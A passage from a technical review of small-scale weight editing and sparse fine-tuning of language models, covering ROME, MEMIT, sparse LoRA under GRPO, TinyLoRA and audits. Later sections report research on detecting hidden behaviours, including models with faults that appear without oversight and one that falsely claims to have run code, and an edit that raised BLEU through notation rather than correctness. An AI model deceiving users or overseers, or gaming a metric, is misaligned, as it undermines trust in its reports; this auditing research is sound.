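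The first search included a better test of whether the edit's direction matters. With answers capped at 8,192 tokens, the original model solved 6 of 48 practice problems and the edited one solved 20. A random direction of the same length gave 10 correct answers, and reversing the chosen direction at half strength gave none. With only 48 problems and one random direction, the random result is hard to distinguish from the original model's. On 1,152 fresh practice problems, the edit raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 484, correcting 377 wrong answers and making 19 correct ones wrong.

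### Fixing one fault or adding a skill

The same 1,023-weight edit also improved several other scores. Without further changes, it raised accuracy on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 20.10 points. An edit made specifically for SciBench changed 787,456 weights and raised accuracy by 17.11 points. This makes sense if the model's main problem on both SciBench and MATH-500 is failing to finish its answers, and the edits fix that rather than teach a subject. In Kundu's runs, every MATH-500 answer that the original model finished was correct.

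Models without this fault gained much less. Qwen3.5-9B already scored 97.70% on MATH-500, and its accepted edits added 1.54 to 3.03 points on three other tests. In six of the 16 searches, four of them on the larger model, the editor kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement. One rejected edit changed 41 million weights and lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, by 0.74 points. Takehi et al. and Kundu also tested Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and neither found a clear gain.

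*Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (Sato, 2026) examines what improved when Claude Opus 5.5 edited Qwen3.5-0.8B in four separate runs. Sato compared each edited model with the original on 50 biology problems, three times each. Both models could run Python code, so Sato could check the logs to see whether a model had calculated the right value even if it never gave that value as its answer.

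| Changed weights | Matrices | Correct answers, out of 150 | Unfinished answers | Python calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,019 | 1 | 16 → 23 | 127 → 111 | 1,401 → 1,343 |
| 64,409 | 1 | 16 → 23 | 127 → 80 | 1,396 → 814 |
| 616,799 | 1 | 16 → 32 | 126 → 87 | 1,401 → 1,096 |
| 51,892,555 | 24 | 16 → 22 | 127 → 69 | 1,401 → 226 |

The edit to 1,019 weights had about the same effect on correct answers as the edit to 52 million. The 52-million-weight edit had a much larger effect on how the model worked, because it removed most of the Python calls, while the edit to 1,019 weights removed only 4% of them.

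In 64 of the 600 pairs, only the edited model gave a correct answer. In 36 of those, the original model had already calculated the right value but failed to submit it. In 13, the edited model corrected the calculation. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sorted these cases from the logs. The edits also made the model finish with wrong answers more often, 153 times compared with 29 for the original.

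On one problem, about the melting temperature of DNA, the edited models calculated the right value less often but reported it more often. Across 100 pairs drawn from ten edited models, the number of responses in which Python produced the right value fell from 60 to 22, while the number of correct final answers rose from 0 to 18.

### Random edits and a check on correctness

An edit can raise a score just because it disturbs the model. Koltcov and colleagues note that Takehi and colleagues did not compare their edit with random edits of the same size, and included this comparison in their own study. Their agent, run by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had to raise Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's BLEU score on differential equations while changing at most 131,072 weights. BLEU measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference answer. Unlike the other editors, this agent could use gradients on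 practice problems, but it could not fine-tune the whole model.

Three runs produced three different edits:

| Edit | Changed weights | BLEU, second-order equations | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.461 | 88% |
| 64 down columns, layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.590 | 80% |
| Two embedding rows | 3,072 | 0.571 | 84% |
| 85 down columns, layer 27 | 130,335 | 0.551 | 84% |
| Random columns and directions, layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.463 to 0.468 | 82% to 86% |
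| First run's columns, random direction | 98,304 | 0.457 | 90% |

The random edits had the same shape and column norms as the first run's edit. One kind changed other columns in the same layers, and the other kept the agent's columns but changed them in a random direction. Neither kind changed BLEU by more than 0.007 on these equations, so the gain depended on the direction of the edit and not on the number of weights changed or how far they moved.

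To find out what the agent had improved, Koltcov and colleagues ran a check that the agent knew nothing about. A program substituted each solution into its equation at five points, with random values for the constants, and counted it as correct if the two sides agreed to within a tiny error. A correct answer passed this test however the model wrote it.

On 119 new equations, the edits raised BLEU by 0.110 to 0.145, but the share of correct solutions was between 76% and 83%, compared with 81% before. By the second measure the edits did not improve the mathematics, but they did change the notation. The reference answers put braces round every subscript, as in C_{1}, while the original model usually wrote C_1. The first run's edit raised the probability of a brace after an underscore from 0.49 to 0.9997. Asking for the reference style in the prompt didn't have the same effect, and it lowered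 the share of correct solutions to between 72% and 74%.

The two measures diverged further when the researchers strengthened the first edit. At 1.5 times the edit's original strength, BLEU was 0.542, still well above the unedited model's 0.461, but the share of correct solutions had fallen from 88% to 40%.

The same agent did improve the model on another task, sorting online comments into seven emotions. The original model often answered with words that were not on the list, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.100. Edits that changed from 10,752 to about 131,000 weights raised the score to between 0.396 and 0.451 on new comments. An edit that only forced the model to choose a word from the list scored 0.101, and random directions scored 0.103. The model's final layer already contained information about the emotion, and the successful edits connected that information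 to the right words.

Ridge regression, an ordinary statistical method, scored 0.424 when the researchers wrote its results into seven embedding rows that the agent had chosen. Logistic regression scored 0.363 in the same rows, even though it changed them more. Its changes had norms of 6 to 12 per row, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for ridge regression. The larger changes made the scores more sensitive to small variations in the model's activations.

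### Computing an edit to one fact

The second and third mathematics edits by Hu, Tang and colleagues were rank-one changes, $\Delta W = uv^\top$, where $v$ sets which inputs the edit responds to and $u$ sets what it adds to the residual stream. In the second search, the editor built $v$ from the difference between activations late in a loop and at its start, then removed the parts it shared with productive reasoning. It built $u$ from the output weights for "Wait" and removed any overlap with digits, arithmetic signs and other protected tokens.

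Researchers had earlier used rank-one edits to change single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called ROME, which starts by locating where the model retrieves a fact. They added noise to the input until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. These tests pointed to the middle-layer MLPs.

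Suppose that $k$ is the vector of neuron activations when the model reads the name of a landmark, and that the down matrix turns it into $Wk$. The editor wants a different output, $v_*$, which will lead the later layers to name another city. ROME finds $v_*$ by gradient descent and then solves for the weights directly. Many matrices satisfy $(W+\Delta W)k = v_*$, and the one with the smallest Frobenius norm is

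$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

ROME uses a slightly different solution, which has the smallest activation-weighted norm on ordinary text:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(\Sigma^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top \Sigma^{-1}k}.$$

$\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs, as before. Multiplying by its inverse turns the edit away from directions in which those inputs are usually large.

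A layer with two inputs and one output shows the difference. Suppose the inputs are usually about 10 and 0.1 in size and vary independently, while the landmark gives $k = (10, 1)$. To raise the output by 1 for the landmark, the first formula changes the weights by (0.099, 0.0099), and the second changes them by (0.00099, 0.99). The second edit has ten times the norm, but it changes the output on ordinary text by about 0.1, compared with 1 for the first. ROME therefore makes a larger weight change to get a smaller side effect.

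The parameter count is again ambiguous. In a matrix with 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns, the size that Hu, Tang and colleagues edited, the editor would choose only the 1,024 numbers in $v_*$, because $k$ and $\Sigma$ come from the model. Before rounding, the edit would still change nearly all of the matrix's 3.67 million entries.

### Why repeated edits add up

A change that touches every entry can also affect facts that other edits have stored in the same matrix. If the editor stores one fact with key $k_1$ and then another with key $k_2$, the second edit shifts the output for the first fact by

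$$\Delta W_2\,k_1 = (v_2 - Wk_2)\,\frac{k_2^\top\Sigma^{-1}k_1}{k_2^\top\Sigma^{-1}k_2},$$

where $v_2$ is the output wanted for the second fact and $W$ is the matrix just before the second edit. The shift is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after weighting by $\Sigma^{-1}$. Otherwise the second edit disturbs the first a little.

Small disturbances build up. Suppose every edit makes a correction of length 1 for its own fact and a shift of length 0.05 for the first fact. If the shifts point in random directions, their total length grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after 400 edits it reaches 1, the length of the correction that stored the first fact. If all the shifts point the same way, this takes only 20 edits.

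The norm of the total change grows by the same rule. If each edit has a norm of 1 and the directions are random, 10,000 edits produce a change with a norm of about 100. The random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from the earlier example has a norm of 82, so on a random input the accumulated edits would contribute more to the output than the original weights. The layer would also add a longer vector to the residual stream, and because later blocks rescale the stream, the contributions of other layers would count for less. Edits that are harmless individually can therefore together damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

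*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method, MEMIT, that stores thousands of facts at once. MEMIT solves for all the facts in a batch together, so it accounts for overlaps between their keys, and it spreads the change over several layers. The change to each matrix can have a rank as high as the number of facts. If the editor later adds another batch without including the old facts in the calculation, the new edits can disturb the old ones in the same way as before.

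## Training a small subset of weights or neurons

When researchers train a subset of a model's weights, they choose which weights may change, and the optimiser sets their new values. The choice of weights can greatly affect the result. In the OLMo-1B experiments described above, training the 4,096 supposed super weights ruined the model, while training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices did no harm.

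### Choosing the weights and masking the rest

The simplest way to choose which weights or neurons to train is at random. This needs no data, and it gives every other selection method a control with the same number of trained parameters.

Many other methods use gradients. The researcher runs the untrained model on $N$ examples and records the gradient $g_n$ of the loss for each parameter on each example. Sehanobish and Lovering compare two scores:

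$$S = \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} g_n\Big|, \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} g_n^2$$

$S$ is high when most examples push the parameter in the same direction. $F$, the parameter's diagonal entry in the empirical Fisher matrix, is high when the gradients are large, whatever their sign. Gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four examples give $S = 1$ and $F = 1$, while gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 give $S = 0$ and $F = 9$.

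Researchers often choose neurons by their activity. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, classed neurons as language-specific if they had a low language activation probability entropy (LAPE). To compute LAPE, they measured how often a neuron's activation was above zero on text in each of 16 languages, rescaled these frequencies to add up to one, and took their entropy. A neuron active in only one language has an entropy of zero, and one equally active in all 16 has an entropy of 2.77.

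A neuron can be active without affecting the output much, so Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the loss gradient with respect to that activation. This score roughly estimates how much switching the neuron off would change the loss. They called a neuron specific to a programming language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and kept those in the top 1%.

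During training, a mask freezes all parameters outside the chosen subset, as in the ten-neuron edit. With an adapter, the mask can go on the matrix $B$ or on the product $BA$. Sehanobish and Lovering mask $B$ and freeze $A$. Each entry of $B$ multiplies a whole row of $A$, so training one entry changes a whole row of the model's weight matrix. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, training 10,000 random entries of $B$ would change about 20 million weights. Mondal and colleagues mask the product, so that $\Delta W = M \odot (BA)$, where $M$ is one for the chosen neurons and zero elsewhere, which directly limits the weights that change.

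Training fewer weights also means that each has to move further. To first order, an edit changes the loss by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the distance that weight $i$ moves. Suppose that training all $N$ weights moves each of them by $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. For a random share $p$ of the weights to produce the same change, each must move by $\delta/p$, and the norm of the edit becomes

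$$\frac{\delta}{p}\sqrt{pN} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\,\delta\sqrt{N}.$$

When only 5% of the weights are trained, each one moves 20 times as far as it would if all of them were trained. The edit changes fewer parameters, but its norm is about 4.5 times as large. Choosing weights with large gradients reduces the norm, because each of them has more effect on the loss.

### Ten thousand entries of an adapter

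Sehanobish and Lovering fixed the number of trained entries in $B$ and varied only their positions. They did not train $A$ because $B$ starts at zero, so changing $A$ has no effect until $B$ changes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 61.2% with 1,600 trained entries when all of them were in $B$, but only 9.3% when they were split between the two matrices.

To find the best positions, they computed the scores on 50 training examples and took the highest-scoring entries across all layers. This took less than ten seconds on one GPU. They used the SFT loss for scoring even when they went on to train with GRPO. The GRPO results were as follows, with accuracy in per cent:

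| Model | Test | Trained entries | Untrained | Random | Chosen by $S$ | Chosen by $F$ | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 10,000 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 10,000 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 50,000 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 10,000 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 43.6 | 42.2 | 41.4 |
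| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 50,000 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 50,000 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 50,000 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 56.6 |

In the Qwen models, training random entries produced almost no improvement, while training the same number of chosen entries worked about as well as training the whole adapter. The small gains from random entries on MATH-500 may not be real, because Sehanobish and Lovering tested a checkpoint every 200 steps and reported the best one. On GSM8K, training random entries failed at every budget from 1,000 to 10,000 entries and at every scaling factor $\alpha$ from 32 to 4,096. In one case, training only 1,000 entries picked by $F$, the smallest budget, took Qwen2.5-3B to 62.4% on MATH-500, compared with 62.6% for full LoRA.

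By contrast, training random entries gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct nearly all of the improvement that full LoRA did on MATH-500. Sehanobish and Lovering included instruction-tuned models to see whether placement still matters when a model earns rewards often from the start, but Llama scored lower before training than Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 50.6%. The Llama runs also used 4-bit weights and a learning rate two to five times higher, so the type of model may not explain the difference.

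The 1.5-billion-parameter model may have improved less on GSM8K than the reported rise from 9.5% to 64.2%. One appendix table gives its untrained score as 44.5%, and the accompanying text describes the runs with random entries as a collapse. A collapse seems unlikely, since random entries trained on MATH barely changed this model's output probabilities. The two baselines may come from different prompts or marking rules. The training prompt specified that the answer should follow four hash signs, and a model without instruction tuning could easily solve a problem without using that format. If so, much of the reported rise came from learning the format, and the gain in mathematics was closer to 20 points.

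The study also measured side effects by training models on GSM8K and testing them on the harder MATH-500. Full LoRA lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 14.8 points, to 34.2%, while training 10,000 chosen entries raised it to 53.8%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, full LoRA raised the score by 11.2 points, so training the whole adapter doesn't always do more harm to performance on other tests than training a subset.

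### Placement under supervised fine-tuning

With SFT, random entries often did nearly as well as chosen ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 53.0% on seven benchmarks before training. After training on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, it averaged 61.6% with 50,000 random entries, 62.1% with entries chosen by $F$ and 62.4% with full LoRA. The small gap between random and chosen entries may be due to $\alpha$, which was 1,024 for the chosen entries and 32 for the random ones.

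Sehanobish and Lovering conclude that placement matters under GRPO and hardly at all under SFT, but results in their appendix show that it can also matter under SFT when the model is small and few entries are trained. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with SFT, training 5,000 random entries gave 13.2% accuracy, while training 5,000 chosen entries gave 62% to 64%. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, the same model scored 17.0% before training, 16.8% after training 5,000 random entries and 21.4% with entries chosen by $F$. Random entries worked much better in the larger Qwen3-4B, where training them raised GSM8K accuracy from 37.6% to 78.2%, close to the 81.4% of full LoRA.

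The evidence from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is also weaker than the paper suggests. According to the text, chosen entries beat random ones by ten points, but in the table, entries chosen by $S$ scored 43.3% and random entries 41.1%. Entries chosen by $F$ scored 31.1%, slightly below the untrained model.

### Why random entries fail under GRPO

Sehanobish and Lovering's explanation is that SFT pushes each parameter in the same direction step after step, while GRPO pushes it back and forth. Almost any subset of parameters would then pick up the training signal under SFT, whereas under GRPO most movements would cancel out and only the few parameters with consistent gradients would learn anything.

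They tested this by recording gradients at the start of training. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the gradients cover. Cosine similarity is close to 1 if successive gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Accumulation efficiency measures how much of the gradient remains when the steps are added together. Each cell gives the SFT value, then the GRPO value.

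| Model and data | Effective rank | Cosine similarity | Accumulation efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 2.6, 21.8 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.90, 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 5.8, 7.7 | 0.61, −0.03 | 0.81, 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 2.0, 8.8 | 0.85, −0.03 | 0.93, 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 2.3, 24.4 | 0.87, 0.08 | 0.93, 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 4.0, 6.6 | 0.78, −0.04 | 0.88, 0.22 |
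| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 1.5, 2.7 | 0.96, 0.41 | 0.97, 0.78 |

Five of the six rows fit the explanation well. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where GRPO gradients had an effective rank of only 2.7 and an accumulation efficiency of 0.78. By that explanation, training random entries should have worked to some extent there, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 8.3 for full LoRA.

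The distances the entries moved are harder to reconcile with the explanation. If the updates to random entries mostly cancelled out, those entries should have moved very little, but they moved about as far as the chosen ones. Under GRPO, the mean squared movement of chosen entries was 1.4 to 2.1 times that of random entries, so a typical chosen entry moved only 1.2 to 1.4 times as far.

The outputs, by contrast, differed greatly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on MATH, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.283 with entries chosen by $F$ and 0.004 with random ones. The average overlap with the original model's top 25 tokens was about 76% for the chosen entries and 99% for the random ones. In the other four models, entries chosen by $F$ produced a KL divergence between 19 and 74 times that of random entries. (All these figures come from the text of 100 test problems, and do not cover the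 answers that the models went on to write.)

The distance here is the norm of the trained entries of $B$, multiplied by $\alpha/r$. The norm of $B$ can substitute for the norm of $\Delta W$ in this case because the frozen rows of $A$ all have a length of about 1.4 and are nearly perpendicular, so the norm of $BA$ is about 1.4 times that of $B$, whichever entries of $B$ are trained. The norm of $B$ is usually a poor substitute, and this relationship doesn't hold for the full adapter, which trains $A$ too.

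The Fisher approximation suggests a simpler reason for the gap in outputs. If we ignore interactions between parameters, KL is about $\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\delta_i^2$. The highest-scoring entries have $F_i$ values 100 to 1,000 times the median, so moving them changes the output far more than moving random entries by the same distance. Low sensitivity can't be the only problem with random entries, because a larger $\alpha$ would then have compensated for it, and increasing $\alpha$ 128-fold didn't help. Noisy gradients would explain this, since a larger $\alpha$ amplifies the noise along with the signal. Random entries therefore seem to do worse under GRPO both because they have little effect on the output and because they move mostly in useless directions.

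It is less certain that the exact entries matter, rather than just the matrices they belong to. The gate and up matrices hold 77% of the entries in $B$, so most randomly chosen entries come from them. The value matrices hold only 0.9% of the entries but 21% to 39% of those chosen by $S$, and most of the chosen entries were in the first five layers. When Sehanobish and Lovering drew a new random $A$, many of the top-scoring entries changed, but they were still concentrated in the same matrices and layers. A stricter control would draw the random subset from those matrices and layers.

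Some ways of choosing which entries to train work poorly. With entries of $B$ chosen by the size of the original weights they affect, GRPO took Qwen2.5-1.5B to 34.2% on GSM8K, about half as far as with the gradient scores. Choosing whole rows of $B$ by their Fisher scores gave 41.6%.

### Fine-tuning the neurons of one language

Yin and colleagues first tested the neurons they had selected by switching them off. When they switched off 4,656 Python neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of Python problems it solved within three attempts fell from 46.3% to 7.9%. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 37.8%. Switching off the 2,752 Python neurons chosen by LAPE lowered it only to 42.8%, so including the gradient gave a much better selection. Switching off the 4,656 neurons also cut the model's JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, so they were not all specific to Python.

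Yin and colleagues next aimed to train the chosen neurons and freeze everything else, hoping to teach the model one programming language without harming its ability in others. But it isn't clear which weights they trained. They write that they unfroze all the parameters in the modules that contain the chosen neurons, and give the gate matrix as an example of a module. That would mean training whole matrices, each with thousands of unselected neurons.

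The reported sizes don't fit this description. One gate matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 58.7 million weights, or 0.73% of the model, but the paper gives the trained share as 0.48% for Python and 0.10% for Java. Both figures match two vectors of 4,096 weights for each chosen neuron, or 38.1 million weights for the 4,656 Python neurons and 8.3 million for the 1,008 Java neurons. The experiment therefore probably did train individual neurons. However, Yin and colleagues use "neuron" broadly. Their percentages imply about 1.4 million neurons in the model, three times the number of hidden MLP units, and they count parts of the attention blocks as neurons.

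Training on Python with the neuron method raised the Python score from 36% to 46%, compared with 42% for a LoRA adapter with 0.53% of the model's parameters. The Go score fell from 48% to 38% with the neuron method and to 34% with LoRA. Java stayed at 56% with the neuron method and rose to 58% with LoRA. All these scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 problems per language, so the neuron method's advantage over LoRA would be two problems on Python and two on Go. Yin and colleagues used a single random seed. They also compared the method with LoRA, not with training an equal number of random neurons, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of neurons mattered.

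Mondal and colleagues compared neurons chosen for a human language with random neurons, and found that choosing them brought no benefit. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on English examples of XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it in other languages. They hoped that also training the neurons for the test language would improve the results.

| Test language | Accuracy without neuron training | Accuracy after training that language's neurons |
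|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Hindi | 75.0% | 74.9% |
| Urdu | 70.0% | 69.8% |

Training random MLP neurons gave similar scores. However, Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and a new classification layer, and they suggest that the adapters on the attention layers were enough to learn the task. The experiment shows that training the chosen neurons added nothing to this, but it doesn't show how well training only those neurons would have worked.

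The two studies also targeted different abilities: writing in a particular language for Yin and colleagues, and classifying sentences for Mondal and colleagues. When Mondal and colleagues set the language neurons to zero, perplexity in that language rose, but XNLI accuracy in Llama 3.1 fell by at most 1.5 points. Neurons that matter for producing a language may matter little when the model only has to choose a label.

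### The fraction of parameters as a measurement

Sometimes a few parameters are enough because the model can already do what the training asks for. In *Quantifying elicitation of latent capabilities in language models* (2025), cited by Sehanobish and Lovering, Donoway and colleagues found that training as few as 10 to 100 random parameters can recover half of a performance gap. They interpret this as drawing out an ability the model already had. They searched over random seeds and training settings, so, as with TinyLoRA, the parameter count leaves out some of the effort.

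Kane and colleagues, whose team includes Donoway, turned this idea into a test for hidden behaviours, called limited-parameter fine-tuning. The auditor trains a random fraction $p$ of the parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps. Another language model then scores the trained model's answers to new prompts. The auditor repeats this with different fractions and computes

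$$R(p) = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all the parameters}}.$$

If the model already has the behaviour, $R$ should rise at a smaller fraction of trained parameters than it does for a control model or behaviour. Here the fraction needed is the result being measured, not a quantity to minimise.

The test can only work with an intermediate number of trained parameters. If too few are trained, no model learns anything. If all are trained, $R$ equals 1 by definition, and even the raw scores of models with and without the behaviour tend to converge.

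| Model | Suspected behaviour | Control | Fractions with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | Five faults that appear without oversight | Harmless twins | 3% to 10% for most, 10% to 50% for laziness |
| Seven AuditBench models | One hidden behaviour each | Qwen3-14B | 10% to 20% |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Apparent distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 15% to 25% |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Apparent distress | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 5% |
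| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | Angry outbursts, recommending hard drugs | 5% |

These percentages don't all refer to the same total. For the models with 14 billion parameters or more, they are shares of the LoRA adapter's parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the paper calls them shares of the total parameters in one place and of LoRA parameters in another. Five per cent of all the weights in such a model would be 400 million, far more than a typical adapter contains.

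The experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the closest to a real audit, because nobody had planted the behaviour. Other researchers had run an automated search for prompts that make the model misbehave. They found some that led it to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs, after roughly a million attempts for each. Before any training by Kane and colleagues, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviours.

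With 5% of the adapter trained, $R$ was 0.64 for false claims about running code (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for angry outbursts and drug recommendations. Angry outbursts first appeared at 10%, with an $R$ of 0.24, and drug recommendations at 15%, with an $R$ of 0.11. This agrees with the search, but the difference may have causes other than a hidden tendency. Developers train models heavily against abuse and dangerous advice, which could make those behaviours harder to teach. Also, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the training examples about running code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the others, so one set may have been closer to the model's usual style.

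For Gemma, $R$ overstates the difference. At 5% of the adapter, it was 0.89 for apparent distress and 0.00 for both Greek and birds. But Gemma scored 15 for distress before training and 39 after full training, so $R$ would have been 0.38 with no training. Kane and colleagues also report a corrected measure that subtracts the starting score. By that measure, the score of 35 at 5% recovers about 83% of the gain. This figure depends on when training stops, because full training had reached 61 after 20 steps before falling to 39. Measured against that peak, 5% of the adapter recovered 43% of the gain, still far more than for Greek or birds.

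The twins are a fairer comparison, since both models in each pair were trained from the same original model on the same user prompts. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour scored higher than its twin for all five behaviours. Earlier attempts to distinguish the twins using prompt attacks had failed.

A real audit would have no twin, so they also trained each of the five models on examples of every behaviour. Four of the five learned their own hidden behaviour almost fully at 5%, and did much worse on the others. The test failed for laziness, which here meant completing only part of a list. None of the models learned it well at 5%, not even the one that already had it. Kane and colleagues suspect that the format was the cause, because the other four behaviours all appear in ordinary prose.

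The fraction of weights that must be trained to produce a behaviour, such as 5%, depends on the training settings. By the first-order estimate above, an optimiser can make up for training fewer weights by moving each one further, using more steps or a higher learning rate. This may partly explain why Donoway and colleagues needed no more than 100 parameters, while Gemma learned nothing about birds from 10% of an adapter in 100 steps. The tasks and models also differed. A fraction is therefore informative only when compared with a control that had the same training settings.

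Kane and colleagues say they have not shown the method to be a reliable auditing tool. They didn't estimate how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a hidden behaviour, and they didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The auditor must be able to change the weights, or use a fine-tuning service that can restrict training to a fraction of them. The auditor also has to suspect the behaviour in advance and supply examples of it, although these needn't match exactly. For an AuditBench model that invents citations, examples that added a wrong author to a real paper were close enough. A positive result doesn't reveal which prompts trigger the behaviour.

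The AuditBench results also come from the easier cases. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of its models and kept the seven that showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The six they dropped included models that subtly favour Russian interests, promote themselves in summaries or flatter the user.

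## Low-rank adapters and how small they can be

A mask limits which weights an edit can change. A low-rank adapter can change every weight in a matrix, but only in certain patterns. With rank one, the weight change is $\Delta W = ba^\top$, and the correction to an input $x$ is

$$\Delta W x = (a\cdot x)\,b.$$

Rank limits how varied a matrix's corrections can be, here to multiples of $b$, but any number of tokens can receive one.

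Suppose every input to a layer is the sum of a shared part $m$ and a part $s$ that differs between tokens. If $a\cdot m = 1$ and $a\cdot s$ stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the adapter adds between 0.9 and 1.1 times $b$ at every token, which is almost a constant shift. If $a$ is perpendicular to $m$ and points along a feature found only in French text, the adapter affects French text and has almost no effect on other text. Both adapters have rank one and the same number of parameters.

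With the usual scaling factor $\alpha/r$, rank doesn't determine the size of the change either. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one terms, and dividing by $r$ averages them. After the first training step, all the terms have the same expected value, so their average has that value too, whatever the rank. Early in training, the learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank setting.

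### From intrinsic dimension to TinyLoRA

The question of how few numbers training needs is older than LoRA. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted training to a random subspace:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the vector of starting weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and the optimiser adjusts only the short vector $z$. The intrinsic dimension is the shortest length of $z$ with which training reaches a chosen share of full performance, usually 90%. It depends on that threshold, the model and the task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the idea to fine-tuning in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

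LoRA, LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA learn progressively less of the weight update. LoRA learns its input and output directions. LoRA-XS takes these directions from the original matrix and learns only how to mix them. TinyLoRA uses fixed random mixtures of such directions and learns only how much of each mixture to use.

With the usual frozen rank of 2, a TinyLoRA adapter can respond only to the two input directions that the weight matrix already stretches most, and can write only along the two matching output directions. It can strengthen, weaken or mix these signals, but it can't make the matrix respond to a new feature. The choice of frozen directions probably matters a lot, since training 10,000 random entries of an ordinary adapter with GRPO barely improved Qwen's base models.

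Morris and colleagues tested several ways to allocate a small number of parameters in 3-billion-parameter models. Raising the frozen rank from 1 to 2 improved results slightly, but raising it further made them worse. Giving each matrix one coefficient shared with few other matrices also worked better than giving it several coefficients shared with many.

This probably explains the 13 in the paper's title. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, or 196 matrices. If every 16 matrices share one coefficient, the model needs 13 coefficients, rounding up. The same rule gives 16 for the 252 matrices of Qwen2.5-3B, which matches the size of the smallest adapter in the paper's results for that model.

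### The 13-parameter result

In their main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems. For the RL runs, they used GRPO for three epochs, sampling four answers per problem and rewarding those that exactly matched the reference.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

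According to the paper, 120 parameters recovered 95% of the possible improvement, which implies that the best large-scale training reached about 96%.

The same paper also has a table of models trained on harder problems from the MATH dataset. There, untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raises it to 91.8%. The final score is about the same as in the first experiment, but the gain is 3.6 points instead of 15. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% from an earlier paper, which may have used a different prompt or marking method. (The 76% also appears in the table, as the baseline for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which may be a coincidence.)

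When Kulkarni and colleagues measured the untrained 7-billion-parameter model again, it scored 90.9% on GSM8K with sampled answers and 91.7% with greedy decoding. GRPO with up to 16 parameters improved the sampled score by at most 0.4 points. They trained on MATH problems and shared the coefficients across all matrices, so their experiment wasn't an exact repeat.

The choice of baseline largely determines how impressive a final score of 91% looks:

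| Untrained accuracy | Gain from reaching 91% | Share of the possible gain, if the ceiling is 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 15 points | 75% |
| 88.2% | 2.8 points | 36% |
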